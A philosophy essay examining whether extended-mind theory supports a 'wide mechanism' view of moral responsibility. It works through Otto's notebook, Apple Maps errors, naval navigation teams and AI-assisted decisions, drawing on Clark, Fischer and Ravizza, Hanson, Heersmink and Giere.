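Parity supports only premise 1, and perhaps only part of it. In *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition*, Smart takes parity to bear only on whether a process is cognitive, not on what its components are or whose process it is. Long multiplication in the head is clearly cognitive, so by parity it is also cognitive when someone does it with pen and paper. But parity doesn't settle whether the desk under the paper is a component too, or whether the process belongs to the person with the pen. Clark and Chalmers need something like their four conditions to make the notebook part of Otto's process in particular.

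Premise 2 must be established separately for each action. Otto's notebook may have hundreds of entries, and on Clark and Chalmers's view each can be one of his beliefs even while the notebook is shut, but only one led him to 53rd Street. His dentist's telephone number played no part, so it is outside the mechanism of that action, just as Jack's idle device is outside Sam's. The comparison with Twin Otto is good evidence that the museum's address played a part. For a real action, an investigator would need to show that the person consulted the tool and acted on what she found there, rather than on something she remembered without it.

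Fischer and Ravizza use "mechanism" for the process that actually leads to the action, but this definition doesn't establish premise 3, because there can be more than one way to pick out that process. Smart uses the word in a different sense, common in the philosophy of science, for a set of components that together produce some phenomenon. He points out that what counts as a component depends on what we want to explain. A shopkeeper's pen and paper are components if we want to explain how she multiplied two long numbers. But if we want to explain why her hand wrote a 7 in the next column, the figures already on the paper are things she was responding to, even though the causal facts are the same.

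So premise 3 needs a reason to prefer the larger process when we judge responsibility. We usually blame people for things like a wrong total on an invoice, and seldom for a misplaced 7. This may favor the larger process, but it doesn't force us to choose it, because Fischer and Ravizza can already explain responsibility for the total by treating it as a consequence of what the shopkeeper wrote.

### Why a part of the mind may not be one's own

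Premise 4 is easy to overlook because Otto's notebook is obviously his. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto himself is best regarded as an extended system, and Heersmink counts Otto and his notebook as a single agent, who uses information he wrote down himself to achieve his own goals. If the notebook is part of Otto, any mechanism that includes it may seem to be his own.

Judith's case shows that this doesn't follow. Her implanted urge is inside her head, so its location is no reason to deny that it is part of her mental life, yet Fischer and Ravizza don't count the mechanism behind it as hers. An ordinary part of the brain can therefore belong to a mechanism that the person doesn't own, and so could a notebook that was just like part of the brain.

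Otto's trust in his notebook is different from taking responsibility, though the two look a bit alike, because trusting an entry only means accepting that it is true. Otto could trust every word in his notebook and still think that nobody could fairly blame him for acting on a mistaken entry. A woman who distrusts her diary, and checks everything in it, could still accept the blame for whatever she does based on it. The two theories also treat a person's history differently. Clark and Chalmers are willing to drop the condition that Otto endorsed the information in the past, whereas Fischer and Ravizza require the person to have taken responsibility beforehand.

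Smart raises a related problem about which agent a cognitive process belongs to. We usually imagine a person bringing a computer into her thinking, but an AI system could also bring a person into its processing, perhaps by sending her the images it cannot classify. Smart thinks the two arrangements could have the same components and causal structure, even though the process would belong to the person in one and to the machine in the other. If he is right, a complete description of how a person and a machine are connected would not establish premise 4.

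Philosophers have suggested deciding whose process it is by asking who created the arrangement, who controls the flow of information, or who should get the credit for the result. The last test is no help here, because it requires us to know already who was responsible, which the argument is meant to infer from whose process it was.

Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, introduce responsibility even earlier. They hold that cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system only if the system's activity has meaning and the system as a whole takes responsibility for it, so nobody could establish premise 1 and leave responsibility until later. But their condition applies to the whole system, which could meet it even if the person in it had not taken responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense.

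### Coupling and constitution

Adams and Aizawa attack premise 1 in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, a chapter in Menary's collection *The Extended Mind* (2010). They begin by asking, as a joke, why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. Clark's answer, they say, would be that the pencil was coupled to the mathematician.

Two things are coupled when they interact closely, as Otto and his notebook do. Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and others of inferring that something is part of a cognitive process because it is coupled to a thinker, which they call the "coupling-constitution fallacy". A nerve that makes a muscle contract is coupled to the muscle but is not part of it, and the release of the nerve's chemical signal is not part of the contraction. They say that if reliable coupling were enough, a rock you always had with you, used often and trusted could become part of your memory.

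Adams and Aizawa think that whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is, and they propose two marks of a cognitive process. The first is that it must involve some content that doesn't derive from convention. The word "dog" means what it does because English speakers use it that way, but nobody had to agree on what a thought about a dog would mean. Otto's notebook contains only words, so all its content derives from convention. The second mark is that cognitive processes work in certain distinctive ways. For example, people remember the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. Adams and Aizawa doubt that there are comparable laws for people combined with notebooks, photo albums and other memory aids. They accept that a mind could extend beyond the head, but they don't think human minds do.

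In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, his reply printed directly after Adams and Aizawa's chapter, Clark asks why a single neuron in a monkey's visual system thought that there was a spiral in front of it. To answer that it was coupled to the monkey would be as absurd as the answer about the pencil, but neurons are still parts of a monkey's mind. It is a mistake to ask whether the part thinks. Clark and Chalmers were asking what kind of coupling makes an object part of a larger system that thinks, and they spent much of their paper on the conditions for this.

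To address derived content, Clark imagines Martians who can store pictures of printed pages in their brains and read them later. We would surely count the stored pages as part of their memories, although the words on them have only conventional meanings. Adams and Aizawa concede that a cognitive process may have some elements without content of their own, such as the equivalent of punctuation, but they insist that a process with no underived content is not cognitive. When Otto reads his notebook, though, the process as a whole includes his brain, which supplies plenty of underived content.

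Clark makes a similar point about morality that is useful for premise 3. Even if a moral agent must be able to think about the good of others, not every part of her needs that ability. By the same reasoning, a notebook's inability to recognise moral reasons need not exclude it from a mechanism that includes someone who can recognise them.

The argument about scientific laws is harder to settle. In *Memento's Revenge*, another chapter of the collection, Clark replies that the processes in the brain may be very mixed as well. Seeing something consciously and using sight unconsciously to guide a movement, for instance, may involve quite different computations. He compares the study of the mind to the study of home audio, which is a coherent subject even if it has no laws of its own. Adams and Aizawa answer that a brain has a limited range of structures, while people can make tools out of anything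 and have them work on any principle.

I think Clark is right that there is no simple fallacy here. He and Chalmers add the premise that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding a person, and they give reasons to think the notebook plays that role.

Philosophers still disagree about how closely the notebook has to match an ordinary memory. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, argues that reasoning from similar functions either lets too much count as cognition or ends in an impasse over how finely to describe the function. Clark prefers a coarse description. For him, it is enough that Otto typically trusts the information and that it guides his reasoning and behaviour in roughly the usual ways. He admits that he doesn't know how to argue further with anyone whose intuitions differ.

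### Control and trust

Clark also answers Keith Butler, who argued that outside resources are not part of the cognitive system because the brain always makes the final decision about what a person does. Clark replies that this test would exclude much of the brain as well. Inga's memory of the address, for example, doesn't make the final decision. The same reply applies to guidance control, because a mechanism has to recognise reasons as well as act on them, and a person without her memories would recognise very few.

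Kim Sterelny objects that other people can tamper with our tools. A rival could alter Otto's notebook, for example. We have learned to be careful with information that reaches us through the senses, but we seldom need to check what one part of the brain passes to another. Clark responds that we often take no such care. People watching a film can miss large changes to a scene while they attend to something else, and he suggests this is because they rely on the scene as a kind of memory. On his view, the less someone guards against deception, the more the information resembles what is already in her head. If Otto became suspicious and started double-checking his notebook, it would stop being part of his mind.

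Clark's test has an awkward result for responsibility. Suppose two nurses use the same printed chart of drug doses. One copies the figures without thinking, and the other checks each one against what she knows about the patient. By the test, the chart is more likely to be part of the careless nurse's mind, but the careful nurse has better control over the doses. The trust that may help make a tool part of someone's thinking can also make her worse at noticing a reason to stop.

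### Embedded cognition and the problem of spread

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, takes the extended view to mean that cognitive states literally contain things in the environment as parts. He prefers embedded cognition, which he considers the more conservative reading of the same evidence. For example, the Tetris measurements show why pressing the button helps the player, but they fit equally well with the view that she rotates the shape, looks at the result and does all her thinking in her head.

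Both sides can claim to offer the simpler theory. Clark and Chalmers save a step in explaining Otto's walk, while Rupert saves psychologists from redrawing the boundaries of their subject. Psychologists will need to distinguish Otto's notebook from his memory in any case, if only because Alzheimer's disease damages just one of them. This weakens the claim that treating the two alike is simpler, but it doesn't refute the extended view, whose defenders can make the distinction within an extended mind.

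Rupert also sees a dilemma in the condition that Otto must have endorsed the information in the past. If the condition is necessary, then an earlier process inside Otto's head has a special status, and the theory starts to look like embedded cognition. If it isn't, a person might count as believing everything in any reference work that she trusts and keeps at hand, including the numbers of thousands of strangers in a telephone directory.

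In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark leaves out past endorsement and keeps the other three conditions. He thinks they give sensible results. Otto's notebook counts, a book in one's library at home does not, and other people count only in rare cases. Google on a mobile phone does not count either, because people don't automatically trust what they find there. The telephone directory probably fails the condition of constant use, since most people would say they don't know a stranger's number, while Otto checks his notebook before saying he doesn't know something. But this depends on people's habits, and it would be harder to exclude someone who always checked her phone before saying she didn't know something.

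It is also unclear why these conditions should determine whether one thing is part of another. Smart observes that whether a piston is part of an engine has nothing to do with trust. He allows that the conditions may have a proper use in arguments about belief, but they aren't a general way to identify the components of a process.

If cognition extended to everything we use, Fischer and Ravizza's test would be hard to apply. A person learns about many reasons from the things she consults, and the more of these things we count as part of the mechanism that the test holds fixed, the fewer we can vary.

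Shared resources make this worse. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024) discuss a system that tells users about works of art by drawing on DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia. They suggest that such a resource could in principle be part of many people's minds at once. An error in it would then be a defect in the thinking of people who had never met and didn't know about the error. Premise 4 could stop responsibility from spreading as widely, because people can trust a database without accepting that others may fairly blame them for acting on it. The ownership condition may therefore limit the wide mechanism even if nobody finds a satisfactory limit to the mind.

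### Tools that work differently from the brain

The arguments about Otto mostly concern how similar his notebook is to a memory. In *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, a chapter of Menary's collection, the philosopher John Sutton argues that tools can extend the mind because they differ from the brain and make up for what it does badly. An "exogram" is a record stored outside the body. Memories change and blend together over time, while a written sentence stays the same, so a person who uses both can do things she could not do with either alone.

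Clark and Chalmers had already described language as a complement to our inner states, and said that a child's brain learns to work with the tools around it. Sutton bases the argument for extended cognition on this complementarity. It gives him a good answer to the objection that notebooks don't follow the laws of human memory, since a notebook that favoured the first and last items of a list, as human memory does, would be much less useful. Clark has to admit that Otto's entries don't merge and reorganise themselves as memories do, and argue that this doesn't matter, while Sutton counts this difference as one of the reasons to keep a notebook.

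However, a tool can complement the mind without being part of it, just as a taxi complements my legs without becoming part of my walking. Smart thinks that whether a process is cognitive does not depend on whether its outer components work like the inner ones. Someone who follows Sutton still has to say which complementary tools are parts of the mind and which are only useful to it. The line need not be sharp, and Heersmink prefers to speak of degrees of integration.

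Sutton's approach best supports a wide mechanism by directing attention to what the person and the tool can do together. A nurse may not remember that two drugs are dangerous in combination, and a printed list of such combinations contains no information about her patient. Together they can recognise a reason not to give this patient the second drug. An embedded theorist can agree, and say that the list has made the nurse better at recognising reasons.

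### If embedded cognition is right

If tools only support thinking, premise 1 is false and the argument from parity to a wide mechanism fails. This need not change who is responsible, but Clowes and colleagues suggest that it sometimes would. In their example, Janet, a recruitment consultant, depends so completely on an AI system to assess candidates that it meets the conditions for being part of her mind. The system's assessments turn out to favour one gender or ethnic group. On the embedded view, they say, attention seems to fall on the developer, because Janet used an opaque tool. On the extended view, the biased decisions came from her own cognitive apparatus, so she seems to be responsible for them.

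They add that the issues are subtle, and the contrast does seem too sharp. Even if the system is only a tool, Janet decided to rely on it and turned the candidates down. She may have seen that nearly everyone on her shortlists was a man. Whether we should blame her depends on what she knew, what she could have found out, and whether she saw herself as answerable for decisions she made in this way. We can ask these questions about the narrow mechanism too, since it includes her habit of accepting whatever the system recommends.

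The extended view might even help Janet. Suppose the assessments would have been just as biased however strong the reasons against discrimination were, and she never questioned them. If the system is part of her mechanism, that mechanism was bad at recognising one important kind of moral reason. It could still be moderately reasons-responsive overall, but her defender can now cite a flaw in her own mechanism, which he couldn't do when the system was outside it. He could also say that she never took responsibility for a process whose bias was hidden from her, although this would be less convincing if she had known that such systems are often biased.

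The same paper has a case about credit, in which Anna, an architect, designs buildings with specialised software. Clowes and colleagues think that she deserves the credit for her designs more than the software's creator does, citing her skill with the program and her control over the flow of information. Both are good reasons to credit her, and someone who thinks that all of Anna's cognition happens in her head could accept them too.

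A wide mechanism may also be defensible without premise 1. The nerve that makes a muscle contract is presumably part of the process that leads to a bodily movement, whether or not its activity is cognitive. So perhaps a tool could be part of a person's mechanism without being part of her mind. *The extended mind and the computational basis of responsibility ascription* (2016) attempts something in this direction. It separates claims about data, causes and computation that Clark and Chalmers conflated, and drops those that critics have shown to be untenable. It then discusses responsibility for joint agents with internal and external computational components, including a person working with a semi-autonomous robot.

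This route makes it hard to say where the mechanism ends. Parity at least offered a limit, because only cognitive processes could count. Without parity, one needs another reason to include the software Janet consulted but exclude the developer who wrote it, the manager who told her to use it and the electricity that kept it running.

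## Who answers for an extended system, 2009 to 2017

In 2012, as Heersmink recounts, Apple replaced Google Maps on its devices with its own navigation program, and early on the program directed some drivers heading for the airport in Fairbanks, Alaska, onto a taxiway across from the runway. Suppose that one of them follows the directions on her phone, an airliner has to brake hard to avoid her car, and a passenger breaks his arm. If the driver and her phone were thinking together as she found her way, one could make three different claims about the injury:

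1. The driver and the phone, as one system, are responsible for it.
2. The driver is responsible for it, because she answers for what the system does.
3. The driver's responsibility depends on the phone, so with a different phone she might have been more to blame, or less.

These claims are different, though easy to confuse. A woman can be responsible for what her dog does, although nobody would blame a third party made up of her and the dog. The driver's responsibility may depend on her phone even if she is completely innocent, because the phone's directions may excuse her.

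A wide mechanism would at most support the claim that the driver answers for what the system does. It changes which process we examine when we judge her, but we are still judging only her. Holding the system itself responsible would take a separate argument. Philosophers have written far more about whether minds extend than about questions like this, and Carter (2025), in *Relational equality for extended minds*, still calls work on the normative side comparatively scarce.

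### Blaming the driver and the car

The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson gives the most radical answer in *Beyond the Skin Bag* (2009). He thinks that when a student looks up a book in a library's online catalogue, the student, the database, and the hardware and software connecting them carry out the search together. He calls such a combination an extended agency. Hanson argues that responsibility for an act lies with the subject that carried it out, and that this subject includes every participant the act needed, human or not. He concludes that the extended agency as a whole is responsible, and calls this joint responsibility. He does not claim that a database could be responsible by itself.

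One of Hanson's examples is a murder by two people. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, where the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson agrees that responsibility requires knowing what one is doing and being able to choose otherwise, and that only the two murderers met these conditions. But he argues that nobody can be responsible for a deed that never happened, and that the murder could not have happened without the car. He concludes that the murderers and the car are responsible together.

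This argument includes too much, because it would also make the victim part of the agency responsible for his own death. The murder needed a victim, and he took part by running into the street. Hanson leaves out participants that are inconsequential or always present, such as the make of the car or the force of gravity, but the victim was neither. The obvious reason to exclude him, that he did not share the plan, would also exclude the car.

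Hanson's earlier version of the argument, in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency* (2008), treated moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. The philosopher Ronald Giere replied in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough* that an object does not become morally responsible for an outcome just by being causally necessary for it, even if we judge morality by consequences. This objection does not strictly apply to the 2009 version, which assigns responsibility only to the whole, but that version still uses causal necessity to decide what belongs to the whole.

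Hanson also has to explain why we don't punish cars. He points out that courts decide guilt before they decide on a sentence, so punishment can't be what makes someone responsible. He adds that we can reasonably see some punishments as directed at an "offending relationship". A court that suspends a reckless driver's licence separates the driver from the car. Parents do the same when they take away a toy their child won't share, or take the child away from one that is too big to move, like a jungle gym.

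Heersmink finds this insight valuable, but replies that only the human suffers from the separation, since the car doesn't care whether anyone uses it. A driving ban is also more one-sided than the word "relationship" suggests, because the banned driver may not drive any car, while her husband may still drive hers. Authorities also withdraw licences from people whose eyesight has failed, without blaming anyone, so separating a driver from a car doesn't necessarily hold the two responsible.

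Hanson also argues from degrees of responsibility. He imagines a girl who learns to ride a bicycle, later gets a driving licence and then becomes President of the United States, with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility grows greatly, yet she is the same person throughout, and we expect her to be careful in all three roles. He infers that there are three different extended agencies, with different responsibilities. But we can explain the growth by what she can do and the damage she can foresee. On that explanation, her responsibility depends on the bicycle, the car and the weapons, but she doesn't share it with them.

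Hanson's best case is one where nobody can work out which participant did what. Eurotransplant, a computerised system, ranks patients waiting for an organ by compatibility, age, waiting time, distance from the donor and the balance between the participating countries. Hanson thinks that if such a system included machine learning, we would eventually be unable to work out how its parts influence each other and could only hold the whole responsible. He answers the objection that this is merely a practical difficulty by arguing that we already treat individuals this way. We blame a thief as a whole because it would be too complex to separate what genes, childhood and training contributed to the theft.

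The comparison works only if the whole system can respond to blame. A thief can understand the accusation and change his ways. A transplant service can do something similar if its staff have procedures for hearing complaints and revising the rules. So can a company, which is why it makes sense to sue or fine one. But the driver and her phone can respond only through the driver, so blaming the pair adds nothing to blaming her.

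On a ship's bridge, joint responsibility would cover the bearing takers, the recorder, the plotter, the conning officer, their instruments and the chart. If the ship ran aground, the navy could break up the team, the equivalent of a driving ban. That might be sensible if competent people had worked badly together. But the navy would still not know whether one of the bearing takers had been careless, and a recorder who had done everything right would be held responsible with the others.

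### Reasons that belong to a team

Cash (2010), in *Extended cognition, personal responsibility, and relational autonomy*, starts from reasons rather than physical participation. People act for reasons, which are mental states such as beliefs and intentions. Cash argues that if a combination of brains, bodies and surroundings does the thinking, the reasons might best belong to a wider entity of which the individual is only a part.

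The bridge team suits this idea well. Suppose the conning officer turns the ship because the latest fix puts it close to a shoal. A bearing taker knows one number, the plotter knows where three lines cross, and the officer knows what the plotter told him. Only the team as a whole has all the grounds for the turn. A driver with a phone is a weaker example, because her reason for the journey is entirely her own and she relies on the phone only for reasons to make particular turns.

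The philosopher Olle Blomberg points out in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* that attributing agency to a system goes further than claiming that cognition is extended. Someone could accept that a bearing taker's thinking includes the scale he reads and still deny that the team has any agency of its own. Hutchins does go this far, attributing perception, memory and even confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) to the team. Blomberg finds that few of the philosophers who cite Hutchins have noticed this.

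To work out what this means for individuals, Cash turns to feminist philosophers who reject the idea that autonomous people are self-sufficient. On their relational view of autonomy, social relationships and norms can support or undermine a person's ability to govern herself. For example, a recorder who can question an officer's figures without fear is more autonomous than an equally clever one on a ship where nobody dares to. Cash concludes that responsibility is fundamentally communal. Individuals can still be responsible, but they are only one of many possible bearers of responsibility, and their responsibility is a special case that derives from the communal kind.

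Individual responsibility is "derivative" of a community in the sense that people presumably learn to see themselves as responsible by living among others who praise and blame them. But people also learn English from others, and what they say in it is still their own. The driver's community taught her the rules of the road and perhaps her trust in maps, but this doesn't make the community responsible for her turning onto the taxiway. In *Cognition without borders*, Cash later describes the early arguments for extended cognition as somewhat individualist and contrasts them with arguments for socially and culturally distributed cognition, a contrast that fits the bridge better than the car.

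### Keeping agency in the people

Giere (2004), in *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems*, accepts distributed cognition but denies that the systems it describes are agents. His main example is the Hubble Space Telescope, whose images depend on detectors, computers, relay satellites and a team of people. In *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2006), he concludes that the people are the only sources of agency in such a system. He thinks that whether to extend words like "mind" and "knowledge" to whole systems is not a straightforward question of fact, so he asks which theory best helps us understand science, and finds that we don't need to treat the whole system as an agent.

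The philosopher Krist Vaesen discusses one of Giere's examples in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*. A person with a desktop computer can multiply ten-digit numbers much faster than she could alone, so the two form a system that performs a cognitive task. Yet it would be odd to say that the system remembers the answer, or regrets forgetting it. Giere therefore calls the system cognitive without saying that it knows or believes anything.

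Vaesen objects that this brings back the view that distributed cognition was meant to replace. If the telescope's data become knowledge only when a scientist interprets and endorses them, then the scientist produces the knowledge and the telescope only supplies evidence. Giere replies in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* that scientific thinking can centre on people without being confined to them. This dispute matters less for responsibility. Even if Vaesen is right and all the knowing happens in individual heads, the people could still be the only ones to blame, as proponents of the embedded view would expect.

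If there is no collective agent, each person on the bridge answers only for their own part. This works when one careless bearing taker causes an accident. It is harder to apply when everyone did their job properly but the procedure had a gap, such as nobody being assigned to watch for swimmers. We can look for an officer who should have noticed the gap, but if nobody could reasonably have noticed it, nobody is responsible. Someone who finds this intolerable has a motive to blame the team, but that doesn't show the team is responsible, because some accidents may be nobody's fault.

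Heersmink agrees with Giere about many large systems but disagrees about a person with a closely integrated tool. He defines an agent as something that can form intentions and carry them out. The front of the brain generates the intentions, but we don't call it alone the agent, because the rest of the body is needed too. Heersmink extends this reasoning to a blind man's cane and Otto's notebook, whose owners have used them so often that they no longer have to think about how. He counts each person and their tool together as one agent.

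Yet he holds that only the central controller, a living human being, can be responsible for what this extended agent does. He argues that the artifact can't be responsible because it has no intentions, doesn't respond to threats, and can't experience punishment.

These are good reasons not to blame a notebook, but they don't show that Otto without his notebook is the responsible one. A forger's hand has no intentions either, and nobody can threaten it separately, but we don't conclude that the forger minus his hand is responsible for the signature. If Otto consists of an organism and a notebook, then blaming Otto means blaming both, in the same harmless sense that blaming the forger means blaming his hand too. Heersmink could avoid this by saying that the notebook helps Otto without being part of him, but then he would be agreeing with Giere. Or he could accept, as Hanson does, that a responsible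 agent can have parts that couldn't be responsible alone, though he and Hanson would still disagree about how closely a thing must be integrated to count as a part.

In the Apple Maps case, Heersmink divides responsibility between the designers and the users. Apple removed the senior vice president in charge of the software, and Heersmink thinks this makes sense because the man was ultimately responsible for the product. But he also expects a minimum of scepticism from drivers whose phones direct them onto a taxiway. He says the same of drivers looking for the Australian town of Mildura who got directions off the highway into a national park.

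This verdict is reasonable, but it shows that the rule about central controllers is incomplete, because the vice president was not controlling anyone's car. The rule must apply only to the components of the extended agent, so that we can still blame outsiders who built or altered one of them. The driver's share of the blame does not depend much on whether the map was part of her mind. She could see tarmac, markings and perhaps aircraft through the windscreen, which gave her an excellent reason to stop. If she ignored what she saw because she trusted the map, we can blame her for that, just as we could if she had trusted a bad memory of the route.

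Heersmink also discusses two accidents on a navy ship. In the first, a sailor hasn't calibrated his alidade, a device for sighting landmarks, and his wrong reading causes the ship to hit a rock. The sailor, the navigator and the captain may share responsibility, depending on the ship's hierarchy and the navy's policy. In the second, the alidade malfunctions, and Heersmink thinks it reasonable to blame none of the three because the accident was beyond human control.

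That overlooks a check used by the teams Hutchins studied, who took a third bearing partly so that a bad one would produce a large triangle on the chart. If the plotter saw such a triangle and ignored it, the accident was not beyond his control, even though a broken instrument had caused the bad bearing.

Heersmink does allow that a group can share responsibility. His example is a team of engineers who discuss whether to release an air-control system with a minor bug. If they release it and it causes harm, he thinks the entire group can be responsible. The engineers consider the moral question together, which a bridge team rarely does while plotting a position every three minutes. A bridge team might do so before entering a harbour in bad weather, and then the case for blaming the team would be stronger, though the instruments would not be part of the reason.

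### What a person's responsibility depends on

The third claim, that a person's responsibility depends on things outside her, can be weak or strong. The weak version is only that outside things affect what she knows and can do, which nobody denies. In *Moral Responsibility Ain't Just in the Head*, Ciurria (2015) defends a stronger version, that outside things help to constitute responsibility, and criticises Fischer's account as too internal.

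The criticism is fair to how Fischer and Ravizza usually apply their notion of a mechanism, but their theory as a whole gives more weight to things outside the person than the criticism suggests. On their theory, two pilots could be exactly alike internally, and only the one whose go-around switch worked would be responsible for the landing. Whether a person owns a mechanism also depends on their past. So the criticism applies best to the inner stage, where the person recognises reasons and decides what to do.

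Even there, one can accept Ciurria's conclusion without accepting that the mind is extended. Being in debt consists partly in what a bank has lent you, but the loan is not part of your mind. Similarly, the driver's responsibility might consist partly in what the road signs showed and what other people were entitled to expect of her, even if all her thinking went on in her head. To establish a wide mechanism, one would still have to show that some of these outside things are part of the process that produced her action.

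Some outside influences make other people responsible. *Socializing Responsibility*, a chapter in the collection *Social Dimensions of Moral Responsibility*, observes that a person can form her beliefs well and still get things wrong because of how signs of reliability are distributed in society. It suggests that institutions or extended agents may then be responsible for her not knowing what she needed to know. The driver had some reason to trust a map from a large, successful company. A bearing taker on a navy ship likewise relies on whoever maintains the gyrocompass, and blaming him for not inspecting it himself would be unreasonable.

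Exactly what a tool contributes also matters. The names of the three claims that Matthias separates in *The extended mind and the computational basis of responsibility ascription* suggest roughly these differences:

- **Data:** some of the information a person uses is outside her head, like the address in Otto's notebook.
- **Causes:** things outside her head help to bring about what she does.
- **Computation:** some of the processing that leads to her action happens outside her head, as when a phone works out a route.

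A paper map can give a driver data and influence her turns, but she has to work out the route herself, whereas a phone works it out for her. On the *Palau*, the bearing log stored data, while the recorder's calculator did some of the computing after the gyrocompass failed. Matthias's joint agents include anyone who hands some of her computing over to her surroundings, as the driver with the phone does. Calling the driver and her phone a joint agent doesn't settle whether she or the pair is responsible for the result.

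Matthias pays particular attention to agents at an epistemic disadvantage, and the computational claim makes the most difference in their case. A driver who plans her route on a paper map can see the airport and has to choose a road past it. With a phone, she may see only the next turn, so she has less chance to notice a mistake early, though she can still refuse to turn when she sees the taxiway. Someone working with a semi-autonomous robot might not have a chance to intervene if it acts before she sees what it is about to do.

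## Which tools count as a person's own

A pilot who joins a new airline uses its speed cards from her first day, whether or not she has thought about who is responsible if one is wrong. The cards may be part of the process that produces her landings before that process is her own. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, she makes the process her own only by taking responsibility for it. Writers on extended cognition have proposed other tests of whether a tool belongs to someone. Most of them measure how well or smoothly the tool works for its user, and the cards could pass them without the pilot accepting blame for anything.

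### Endorsement and trust

Clark and Chalmers's suggestion that Otto must have endorsed his notebook's entries in the past comes closest to the ownership condition, because both conditions depend on a person's history. An address that a stranger slipped into the notebook would fail the endorsement condition, much as Judith's implanted urge fails the ownership condition.

But Otto endorses his entries one at a time, by accepting each as true, while taking responsibility covers a whole kind of process, including results nobody has seen yet. When a phone works out a new route, its owner can't have already endorsed it. A strict test of past endorsement would count an old list of addresses as the owner's but exclude everything the phone calculates. Ownership can cover both, since a driver can accept in advance that others may fairly blame her for where she goes when she follows her phone.

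Automatic trust is a better criterion for computing devices, but it helps little in deciding who is to blame. A clerk who turns someone away because "the computer says no" trusts the computer completely and offers that trust as an excuse.

### Degrees of integration

Heersmink thinks a tool can be more or less integrated into someone's thinking along several dimensions, with a grey area between the clear cases, so it is a mistake to look for a cutoff. He contrasts traffic signs, which help a driver find her way around an unfamiliar city, with personalised maps on a phone that detects her location. The table applies his dimensions to both.

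| Dimension | Traffic signs | Personalised map |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | One way, from the sign to the driver | Both ways, since the map responds to her requests and movements |
| Access | Only where there is a sign | Nearly everywhere |
| Durability | A few seconds at each junction | Months or years of regular use |
| Trust | Usually high | Usually high, depending on her experience |
| Transparency in use | High, since she rarely has to think about how to read a sign | High after some practice |
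| Ease of interpretation | High | High if the screen is uncluttered |
| Personalisation | None | Her saved places and preferences |
| Transformation | Little change in how she finds her way | She may stop memorising routes |

Heersmink ranks the map above a road sign on information flow, access, durability, personalisation and transformation, and concludes that the map is the better candidate for being part of the driver's thinking. He doesn't rely on the other three dimensions, where the road sign does about as well.

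One of Heersmink's own examples shows that a tool can be well integrated with one person's thinking while the decision it informs belongs to someone else. Peter-Paul Verbeek had argued that ultrasound scans in pregnancy share in the moral agency behind parents' decisions, because they reveal conditions such as heart disease. Heersmink replies that the scan is only an input to the parents' thinking, although the technician who operates the machine might be using a well-integrated tool. Yet the technician is responsible for the quality of the scan, while the parents decide what to do about the pregnancy and have to answer for that decision.

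Heersmink thinks that writing a list of pros and cons can extend a person's moral reasoning, because she works back and forth between the page and her thoughts. A professional code of ethics only supports her reasoning, since someone else wrote it and information flows only from the code to her. But an engineer may find a reason in the code that she would never have listed herself, so the code may do more than the list to help her recognise moral reasons, even though it is less integrated with her thinking. If she has also promised her colleagues to follow the code, she has probably gone further towards making the decisions she bases on it her own.

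Clowes and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that personalisation is the dimension closest to ownership. They describe someone who goes on a diet while using an AI system that has learned to anticipate her wishes from her past behaviour. It keeps showing her special offers on takeaway meals, and at one point a pizza arrives that she didn't expect. The system gets in the way of her decision to diet precisely because it fits her old habits so closely.

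### Credit for what a device knows

Many epistemologists think that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it is true in good part because of the believer's own ability, so a lucky guess doesn't count. If a device can be part of someone's ability, she may deserve credit for a true belief she forms with it. Philosophers call the result extended knowledge.

Clowes and colleagues borrow an example from Clark, in which someone wears a display that shows her facts about women's basketball. Suppose she tells a friend how many points a player scored last season. Other people compiled the figures, and she has done little except wear the display. She would deserve more credit if she had learned that it is reliable about scores but slow to register transfers, and relied on it accordingly.

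Suppose the manufacturer finds a bug and corrects a wrong figure overnight. On the extended view, her belief may have changed from false to true while she slept. The manufacturer deserves the credit for the correction, though she might deserve a little for choosing a company that fixes its mistakes.

Credit of this kind can't replace ownership, because it requires the belief to be true, and questions of blame often arise when a belief was false. If she is a sports reporter and prints the wrong figure without checking it, she may owe the player an apology, even though the mistake was in the database. Someone can also own a process that shows no ability, such as tossing a coin.

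### Extending control instead of cognition

Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, proposes that what extends into our tools may be control, and that we might then do without extended cognition. The argument starts from the philosopher Josh Shepherd's account of control, which comes in degrees. Roughly, an agent controls what she does to the extent that:

1. what she does comes close to what she intended;
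2. it would also come close in a wide range of other circumstances;
3. she succeeds in the way she normally does, and not because, say, a gust of wind carried her badly thrown ball into the basket.

Gentry replaces "intended" with a broader notion of having a goal, so that machines can qualify. They mainly need feedback. An ordinary toaster heats the bread until its timer runs out, but a toaster that measured how brown the bread was could correct itself. Gentry's main example is a camera's autofocus. When the subject is out of focus, a small mirror splits the light into two images. A sensor calculates how far apart they are, and a signal moves the lens to bring them together.

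A photographer and his camera form a single extended control system when three criteria hold:

- **Information processing:** the camera processes information about the lens and keeps it under control without his help.
- **Expectation:** he reasonably expects the camera to focus, though he need not know how it does so.
- **Delegation:** he makes the camera's work depend on him, and it takes over a goal that his own intention entails. He can't take clear pictures, for example, unless something focuses the lens.

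Gentry offers these as minimal benchmarks, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. One reason to prefer control to cognition is that we understand control better, so there is less dispute about what is supposed to extend. A theory of control also supplies the premise that Adams and Aizawa say is missing from arguments based on coupling. Finally, many people find it strange to call a notebook cognitive, but few people object to saying that a thermostat controls the temperature.

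Extended control works well for an autopilot. The pilot arms it, reasonably expects it to follow the beams, and leaves it to correct the jet's course by feedback. But her displays don't steer anything, and neither does Otto's notebook. Extended control therefore covers the part of the landing that Fischer and Ravizza could already treat as an outer process. It leaves out the information she relied on when she decided, so it can't replace extended cognition in the case that began the debate.

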